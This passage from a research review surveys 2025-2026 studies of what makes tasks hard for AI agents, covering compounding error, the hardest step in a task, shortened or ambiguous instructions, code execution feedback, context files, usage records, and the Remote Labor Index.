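The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. Their main comparison still holds because the puzzle with three pairs has a solution. The objection about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The models also made their first wrong move after only 40 to 50 moves. A model that cut its answer short to save space would still write correct moves up to the point where it stopped.

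Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They let the model solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which needs almost 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat.

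The reason lies in the rules. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is separated from their own agent and the same two moves work until everyone is across. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences of moves are safe. Repeating an easy decision a hundred times was therefore less difficult than making a handful of hard ones.

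Lawsen's program is especially relevant to agents because they can run the code they write. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves by hand, but an agent with a code tool only needs to write a short program and run it. The length of the shortest solution then poorly predicts how many steps the agent has to take.

### What newer models changed

Newer models can handle larger puzzles, but their accuracy still drops abruptly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, at a size that differed from puzzle to puzzle. They interpret sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that real reasoning would get worse gradually.

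Compounding error undermines that inference, at least for Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The drop looks sudden when the success rate is plotted against the number of disks, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

Another of the 2025 findings may no longer hold. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less reasoning once a puzzle became too hard. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the length of Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning instead grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks.

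The largest change came from a different scaffold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. In each call, the model received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to supply one move. The scaffold discarded badly formatted or unusually long answers and called the model repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes.

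Voting changes the arithmetic of compounding error. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer gets ahead by k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. This worked for Meyerson and colleagues because the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, and because errors in separate calls were mostly unrelated. They also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one.

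### Step counts in benchmarks

Benchmarks of more ordinary tasks give mixed evidence. For *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people in China recorded what they did on their own phones, such as searching for something in an app. Agents then tried some of the same requests on a real phone. The more actions the person had needed, the less often the agents succeeded.

The scoring rule probably doesn't explain this. An agent failed automatically if it took more than 2.5 times as many steps as the person, which is a stricter limit for short tasks. Seven extra steps would fail an agent on a four-step task but not on a 20-step one. However, the requests differed in more than length, and Yang and colleagues assume that those with more actions were also more complex.

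Tasks of medium length were the hardest in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (dos Santos and Oliveira, September 2026). The study grouped 30 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, by the number of steps in a reference solution. It compared a basic agent with one that also had a checking module, which blocks impossible actions before they reach the simulation and intervenes when the agent gets stuck.

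| Length | Tasks | Average steps | Basic agent | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 20 steps) | 10 | 12 | 33% | 65% |
| Medium (21 to 50) | 8 | 29 | 12% | 12% |
| Long (over 50) | 12 | 94 | 26% | 41% |

If every step were equally risky, the long tasks should have been by far the hardest. The basic agent succeeded on 33% of tasks of 12 steps, which corresponds to an accuracy of 91% per step. At that accuracy, it would have practically no chance of completing 94 steps. Either the steps in the long tasks were much safer, or the agent could recover from most of its mistakes there.

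Checking for invalid actions doubled success on the short tasks but did not improve it on the medium ones. Invalid actions had evidently caused many of the failures on short tasks, while something else caused the failures on medium ones. Scores also varied widely between tasks of similar length. When the agent also had a memory of earlier attempts, it averaged 85 points out of 100 on a task of about 80 steps and 11 points on one of about 70. There were only eight medium tasks, so their low success rate may reflect their subject matter rather than their length. The agent also used small models that are far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

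### The hardest step

Steps that differ in difficulty could explain all of these exceptions. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the formula for compounding error becomes

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When the success rates of the steps are multiplied together, the product can't be higher than the lowest rate. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 100 easy steps and a 30% chance on one hard step completes the task 27% of the time. Doubling the number of easy steps lowers this only to 25%, but making the hard step as easy as the others raises it to 90%.

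Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, measured models' error rates at each step of two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the error rate was low throughout, at most 8% for o4-mini with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of checkers on a line must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. The models made almost no errors on most steps of this puzzle, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few. They gave GPT-5.2 the correct strategy and asked for one move per call. They then tried voting and a method called lookahead, in which the model works out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagree.

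| Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle that takes 288 moves but never solved the one that takes 255. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it lowers accuracy on steps the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time. Lookahead helped because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model can notice the mistake and correct it.

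The hard steps were largely different for each model, so neither a person reading the puzzle nor a predictor that looks only at the task can identify them in advance. A task made up almost entirely of small, easy parts can still contain one that a particular agent can't do. This may be one reason why having many small parts, one of the 25 factors tested on METR's tasks, did not clearly make tasks easier than their length predicted.

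The number of steps predicts difficulty well when the steps are alike, each depends on the one before, and the agent can't repair its mistakes. Adding numbers from a list and solving Tower of Hanoi by hand come close to meeting these conditions. Most tasks people give agents mix routine steps with a few difficult ones, so the hardest step can matter more than the number of steps.

Repeated attempts help to show whether an agent fails because of random slips or because of a step it can't do. A step it can't do stops every attempt at the same place, whereas random slips happen at different places and let some attempts succeed. GPT-5 failed a third of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt, which looks more like the effect of hard steps, although a task with very many risky steps would also make every attempt fail. Recording where each failed run first went wrong would help to distinguish the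 two causes. Human completion time can't, because a step the agent can't do may take a person less than a minute.

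## Experiments that change the instructions, the feedback or the context

Experiments that change only one feature of a task can show whether that feature itself affects agents' success. But some changes affect more than one feature. For example, deleting an error message from a bug report makes the report vaguer and also removes a clue to where the fault is. The size of an effect also depends on how much the researchers remove.

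### Shortened instructions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies ambiguity by using GPT-4o to reduce each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to a summary that omits the details needed for a repair. It tests six models in three conditions. The agent receives the full report in the first condition and only the summary in the second. In the third, it receives the summary, is told that details are missing and must question a simulated user who has the full report.

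All six models did better when they asked questions than with the summary alone, and better still with the full report. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% over its level with the summary alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 39.6% of the bugs when it asked, which was about 80% of its success rate with full reports, so that rate must have been about 50%. Since no model gained more than 74% from asking, its rate with summaries alone must have been at least about 23%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report rate by asking, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

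The gap between full and shortened reports is only partly due to shortening, because agents given the full reports also received comments from the developers' discussion of each bug. The simulated user had these comments too, and knew which files needed changing.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shortened the instructions for professional tasks to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out, for example, where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts rated GPT-5's work lower with the short instructions than with the full ones. The model had particular trouble working out the context.

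Models released in 2026 still have this weakness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, in which either the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules are ambiguous or missing. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, two DeepSeek v4 models and GLM-5.3 with four scaffolds each, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the original task and obeyed all the original rules.

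| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows zero because agents broke rules that nobody had told them, though they finished the tasks as often as before. In one task, for instance, the complete instructions forbid access to certain material and the incomplete ones don't mention it. A cautious agent could have asked for permission, but the result mainly shows that agents don't guess unstated rules. The rows on goals and context are better evidence of difficulty, because in those rows agents mostly failed to finish the work.

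Success with complete instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but the lowest average success rates across the six incomplete versions.

### Failing to notice what is missing

An agent with incomplete instructions can fail because it can't get the missing information, or because it doesn't realise it should ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks, then running them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The tasks came from several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. The success figures below show how often at least one of three attempts passed.

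| Benchmark and model | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete, may ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

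On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in most runs and recovered all of the score it had lost when details were deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also ask but rarely did, and its score didn't improve. Its remaining failures may have come largely from not asking, since the user could have supplied the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run but still finished 26 points below its original score, so an agent has to ask the right question and use the answer as well as notice that details are missing.

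The 100% scores result from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each passed at least once in three attempts. Some of those passes were probably lucky, so scores might have dropped a little even with the instructions intact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not used to choose the MCP-Atlas tasks, and its score on them still fell by 48 points.

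Pu and colleagues also chose which incomplete versions to include, and half of those for MCP-Atlas were ones that agents had consistently failed in trial runs. The average drop therefore doesn't estimate the harm from a typical omission.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents can tell a complete bug report from an incomplete one. They gave each agent either the full report or the summary and told it that it could ask questions. The results below are for the prompt that most strongly encouraged asking.

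| Model | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the report was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models were good at telling incomplete reports from complete ones. Llama asked questions about nearly every report, while Qwen 3 Coder asked none. With a neutral prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the incomplete reports. When the researchers forced Qwen to ask, it used the answers well, so its failure to ask was separate from its ability to do the repair.

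How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. Its average score on the parts of each task rose by 26 points with the user who was waiting to help and by 17 with the executive. The scaffold also affects how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked for clarification in 27% of incomplete tasks when they ran in NullClaw, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three scaffolds.

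Nobody answered those questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced its result with its average result on the complete version of the same task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 19.4% to 29.1% when context was missing. These estimates assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start.

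### The same information in pieces

Models also do worse when they receive information late, even if they have all of it by the end. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for programming, mathematics, writing and other tasks into short pieces. One is a problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The split version begins with only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

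"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When an instruction was split into pieces that arrived one message at a time, scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. When all the pieces arrived together as a list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The gradual format also gave models an advantage, because they could try an answer after each message and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

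The models kept most of their ability. Their scores in the best tenth of conversations fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then held on to their wrong answers. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it reached with the original instructions.

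The drop in scores is smaller for some newer models but has not disappeared. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 627 instructions of the same six kinds. Scores fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for the older GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B.

They then replayed the conversations with each of the models' earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by 22 points on tasks that require calls to other software, which suggests that the models' own wrong assumptions had misled them. It lowered scores by 13 points on programming tasks, probably because earlier drafts of the code were useful. The average gain over all tasks was only 3 points. A model's earlier mistakes can therefore mislead it outside the artificial addition task in which Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning,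 but removing all its earlier replies doesn't help on every kind of task.

In both studies, the models answered in a conversation instead of working through a task with tools. An agent that can reread files and run its code may recover more easily, but it may also have done more work based on a wrong assumption by the time the user corrects it.

### Running code

Few experiments isolate the effect of feedback, although many researchers believe it strongly affects difficulty. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment as the first to vary only an agent's ability to run code during program repair. They used 200 bug reports, 100 each from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, two subsets of SWE-bench. Agents could always read and edit the program. In the restricted condition, the researchers told agents in the prompt not to run tests and did not install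 the software the program needs to run.

| Agent and model | Bug reports | No code execution | Unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

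For Claude Code and Codex together, running code raised success by 1.25 percentage points. In 21 of 400 pairs of attempts, only the attempt with execution succeeded, and in 16, only the attempt without it did. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit on these bugs is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

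Claude Code did not always follow the prompt and still got usable test results about 0.4 times per task, compared with about 5 times when it could run code freely. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then repaired 63% of the bugs, 4 percentage points fewer than with unlimited execution, and used 62% fewer tokens.

Running code helped so little partly because agents rarely needed it. Claude Code and Codex finished 54% to 66% of the tasks with a single edit, and even without running code they chose the right file more than 95% of the time. The feedback was also unreliable, since 81% to 100% of their failed repairs had passed the tests the agents chose to run. The experiment therefore measures the value of running code with imperfect tests. Access to the benchmark's own tests could help much more.

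Memorization could also hide a benefit of execution, since an agent that saw a repair in training doesn't need to test it. Lin and colleagues argue against this because Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before SWE-bench Verified was released, but Verified is a selection of older public bug reports, so the model could have seen the repairs. Better evidence against memorization is that Codex wrote the same repair with and without execution in only 1% of cases, though a model can remember the idea behind a repair without its exact text.

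### When feedback matters more

Withholding feedback has had a large effect on harder or less familiar work. *CheckerBench* (2026) has agents write static-analysis checkers, programs that look for a particular kind of fault in other code. In one condition, the agents could start the compiler and the analysis tool but received a neutral reply instead of the output. They solved substantially fewer of the 300 tasks. On the 43 tasks they solved both with and without feedback, they needed an average of 63 turns without it and 45 with it. Without feedback, 16 of the 64 alerts their checkers produced were false, compared with 2 of 78 with feedback.

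Each task was run only once in each condition, and differences in when and how the runs were done may have affected the results. Still, the contrast with bug repair is plausible. An agent can often see how to fix a few lines of Python by reading them, but a checker has to compile and work with a specialised tool, and it is hard to foresee every error.

The quality of feedback can matter as much as whether the agent gets any. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs to make simulated flying robots handle objects, and revised them after each attempt. They succeeded in 31.7% of attempts with the most basic feedback and 48.3% with a record of what the program had done. Success reached 75% when the agent could also write a second program to look at the scene from new angles and test why the attempt had failed. This last method gave the agent more work to do as well as more information, and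 the experiment used only six tasks.

Even on SWE-bench Verified, better tests seem to help. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one model learned to write tests and another learned to revise its repairs in response to the results. The success rate rose from 68.3% before the feedback to 72.6% after it. Some of the gain may come from the extra chance to revise rather than from the test results.

Agents don't always use the feedback they could get. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 inspected images of its finished documents in only 15% of cases. A prompt with detailed instructions for checking raised this to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the rate at which experts preferred the model's work to a human's rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also gave advice on fonts and file types, so checking may not explain the whole improvement.

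These experiments support METR's suspicion that feedback affects difficulty, but they don't support a single general figure for its effect. The main bug-repair result comes from two models from 2025, and a newer model might need tests even less or make better use of them.

### Background documents and surplus text

Many programmers now keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells agents how a program is organised and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without such files. Files written by developers slightly raised the success rate and files written by language models slightly lowered it, but neither effect was statistically significant. Agents given a file followed its instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the program, which made every task longer and more expensive.

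*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reached a similar result with two leading agents on 17 real tasks. The agents received no context file, one that was always in view, or one they could consult when needed. Over 288 runs, these differences had no measurable effect on success, though an effect of up to 10 or 15 percentage points remains possible. The agents failed because they couldn't write the correct change, and a context file couldn't supply the knowledge they lacked.

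These results seem to conflict with *AM-Bench*, in which missing context reduced success from 76.5% to 19.4%. This is probably because an agent can reconstruct much of a context file by reading the program, but can't work out which of several data sources the user means. A context file also may not contain what METR's maintainers knew about their own code, which may include reasons nobody wrote down.

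Results on file locations in *Ambig-SWE* fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60% of the bugs when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it had not. The gap was smaller for the newer Claude Sonnet 4 (67% and 61%), perhaps because it is better at finding the files itself. However, the agents decided when to ask, so the bugs in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

More text in the context can also lower performance. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the small Qwen model repaired 14% of the Lite bugs when told to run only one test, but 6% when it could run tests without limit. With unlimited runs, test output took up space in its small context window, and it produced a repair, correct or not, for only 50 of 100 bugs, compared with 74 under the one-test limit. Claude Code and Codex showed no such gain from a limit. Excess text may therefore be a serious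 problem mainly for models with small context windows.

### How the effects compare

Experiments on missing information and on feedback both tested GPT-5.2, so their effects can be roughly compared. On SWE-bench Pro, deleting information from the task description lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points. On the easier bugs used by Lin and colleagues, preventing it from running code lowered its success rate by an average of half a percentage point. Context files had no clear effect on similar work by other agents. For bug repair, an incomplete description seems to matter much more than being unable to run code or lacking a context file.

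The ranking could be different in other experiments. Pu and colleagues chose many of the details to omit because agents had failed without them, and they counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. *CheckerBench* shows that feedback can matter a great deal on other programming tasks. There is also no common unit for comparing the size of changes such as deleting a file name and blocking a compiler.

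The ambiguity experiments did not time people on the altered tasks, so they do not show how much of the effect human completion time would explain. If a person would need an extra three hours to find out which data to use, the incomplete task also takes people longer. Ambiguity is a separate source of difficulty only to the extent that agents do worse than this longer time predicts.

### What artificial omissions leave out

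Researchers usually create ambiguity by deleting information from a clear task, so that they still know the right answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with bug reports that human annotators had judged incomplete. The real reports contained more code, error messages, reproduction steps, links and unfinished thoughts. Some were as vague as the summaries, but on average the summaries contained less information that an agent could use. The experiment may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary vagueness in bug reports.

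Simulated users also make the problem easier because they start with a precise goal, have the missing details ready and answer at once. A real user may not know the answer, may give a wrong one or may change their mind after seeing a first version. Laban and colleagues think their experiment underestimates the losses in real conversations because every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information.

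Real requests can also have several acceptable results, but these experiments score the agent against one original task. For example, deleting the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a clear request to find all users, so an agent that returns all users has made no mistake. Pu and colleagues tried to remove such cases and found 18 among 233 altered tasks from one benchmark. Their method catches a case only if all attempts fail in the same way, so some may remain.

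Testing natural ambiguity would require real incomplete requests and a reliable account of what each person meant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not use the naturally vague reports in SWE-bench because no verified complete versions of them exist. Without complete versions, researchers can't tell whether an agent improved because it received the missing information or for some other reason.

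## Evidence from real use and paid work

Records of real use contain millions of requests as people wrote them, including vague ones that experiments can only imitate. But the records don't include correct answers or measurements of how long the same work takes a person. Anthropic's researchers had a model estimate how long each request would take a person and whether it succeeded. Studies of paid work use human judges instead.

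### Success and task length in Anthropic's records

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations from Anthropic's chat service and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, all from one week in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each anonymised transcript and answered questions about it, such as how long the work would take a competent professional without AI, how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the request, and whether Claude had completed the task.

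| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Human time at which success falls to 50% | 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

For the last row, they sorted the transcripts into the work tasks listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and fitted a straight line to the tasks' average times and success rates. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. METR's 50% horizon for Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours, which looks similar to the task length at which success fell to 50% in the API data.

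Success fell more slowly with human time in the API data than on METR's curve. A fall from 60% to 45% cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. On METR's curve, with its typical slope of 0.6, that takes one doubling of human time. In the API data it took more than two doublings, so the slope was at most about 0.26. With METR's usual slope, an agent that passes 60% of one-hour tasks would pass only 27% of five-hour ones. In chat, success fell even more slowly than in the API data.

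The 50% point means little when the slope is this shallow, because raising the success rate by five percentage points would make the API horizon about 1.7 times as long. The 3.5-hour figure also depends on how the tasks are weighted. A straight line fitted to all the API records would pass through their averages, 1.7 hours and 49%, so it would already be below 50% at 1.7 hours. The published line crosses 50% later, presumably because it counts each O*NET task once, however often it occurs. If so, the most common requests succeed less often than their length suggests.

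The kind of work affected success more than its length did. In chat, Claude succeeded at 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests about managing everyday life. The software tasks would take a person 3.3 hours on average, and the everyday tasks 1.8 hours. Chat success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so this difference in length explains little of the 17-point gap.

Success in chat varied little with the education needed to understand the request, from 70% for requests a reader could understand without a high school education to 66% for those at college level. This measures how hard the request is to read, not how much knowledge the work takes. "Make me a chess app" is easy to read, but building the app takes programming knowledge. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude's output took about one more year of schooling to understand than the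 prompt did, and 1.7 more years when users asked for apps and websites.

### Users choose the tasks

METR gives every agent the same tasks, but users choose which tasks to give Claude. Suppose Claude would fail 80 of 100 long tasks, and users recognise 60 of those 80 and do them themselves. They delegate the other 40, of which 20 succeed, so the recorded success rate is 50%, compared with 20% if they had delegated all 100. If users screen long tasks more carefully than short ones, success will appear to fall more slowly with length than it does.

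There is some direct evidence that users choose tasks that suit the model. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used the model most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest. Users also match models to tasks. In the March 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that people chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks on the chat service but only 12% of tutors' tasks.

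Users' choice of which tasks to delegate can also lower the measured success rate. In chat, an attempt takes an estimated 15 minutes and a success saves an estimated almost three hours, so trying is worthwhile on average even if only one attempt in ten works. Users may therefore delegate long tasks that will probably fail. The records can't show which effect is larger, because they don't cover the work people didn't delegate.

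For the same reason, the records are a poor measure of progress. Appel and colleagues point out that users may give a better model harder versions of the same tasks, so its success rate could stay the same or fall.

### Long work arrives in pieces

A chat conversation counts as one task even if the user corrected Claude many times. Anthropic reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming agent, had one human prompt. A 19-hour horizon in chat therefore describes a person and a model working together. Appel and colleagues suggest that users break complex work into smaller steps and correct mistakes at each one.

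The API data, by contrast, can break up long jobs, because each record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, with no link to other records. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits its work into smaller calls that count as separate tasks. If errors compound, a job of 13 calls that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time, but the records would show 13 short tasks with a 95% success rate.

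Success also varies with the user's experience. Anthropic found that conversations with people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with newer users. The gap was about 3 points when both groups brought the same narrowly defined task. Experienced users may have learned to give better instructions, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, leaving the more successful users in the experienced group.

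### A model grades the success

Claude judged success from the transcript alone, so its grades couldn't reflect whether the code later ran or whether the user discarded the essay. Appel and colleagues checked the grades against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. They kept a simple question about success because its answers matched the researcher's better than those to a more detailed question. They describe their measures as accurate in direction but not exact.

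A model that misses a mistake while doing the work may miss it again while grading. Such mistakes are probably easier to overlook in a long analysis than in a short answer, which would also help explain the shallow slope. Failure may also be easier for the grader to see in some kinds of work than in others. When a repair doesn't work, the user often comes back with the error message, but a bad travel plan looks fine until the trip. This difference could explain part of the gap between software and everyday life.

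As with METR's human times, random errors in the time estimates matter less than systematic ones, such as overestimating how long people take to write marketing copy. Each O*NET task in the fit averages at least 100 conversations.

### The Remote Labor Index

In tests built from freelance projects, users don't choose the tasks or help along the way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them samples of earlier work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include product designs, animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The freelancers reported that the projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, with a median price of $200.

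The agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The judges agreed 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but some work, especially in design, met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

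At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%. In roughly 400 evaluations, evaluators gave the following reasons for rejection, sometimes several for one piece of work.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

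One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, and a web game worked but had amateurish graphics. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though the later models used stronger scaffolds. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

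### What software horizons would have predicted

With an agent's software horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve gives a predicted success rate for a project of the median length.

| Agent | Software horizon | Predicted for 11.5 hours | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2 hours | 18% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 51% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 75% | about 21% |

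Allowing for the spread of project lengths changes the predictions to about 23%, 51% and 70%. Opus 4.6's horizon may have been nearer seven hours, but that would still predict 40%. Fable 5.2 also did worse than a horizon of one working week would predict, though by a smaller margin.

For Sonnet 4.5 and Astra, the actual odds of success were about a tenth of the predicted odds. On METR's curve, making every project 14 times as long would reduce the odds by the same factor. Several features of the projects could explain the gap, but how much each contributes can't be determined from the scores alone.

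The observed failures support lack of feedback more than any other explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their work or fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and interacting with it. Telling an agent to check was not enough, since Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to take screenshots of its files and inspect their quality but still completed only 2.1% of its tasks.

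The projects also come from fields that METR's software tasks hardly cover, and horizons for computer use were already much shorter than those for programming. The selection of projects made this difference larger. For example, Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which agents are comparatively good at, because judges couldn't easily assess it on their web platform.

Missing context could matter too. The freelancers supplied the briefs, and reviewers checked that each contained enough information, but agents were prompted not to ask questions. A freelancer who was unsure what the client wanted could normally have asked.

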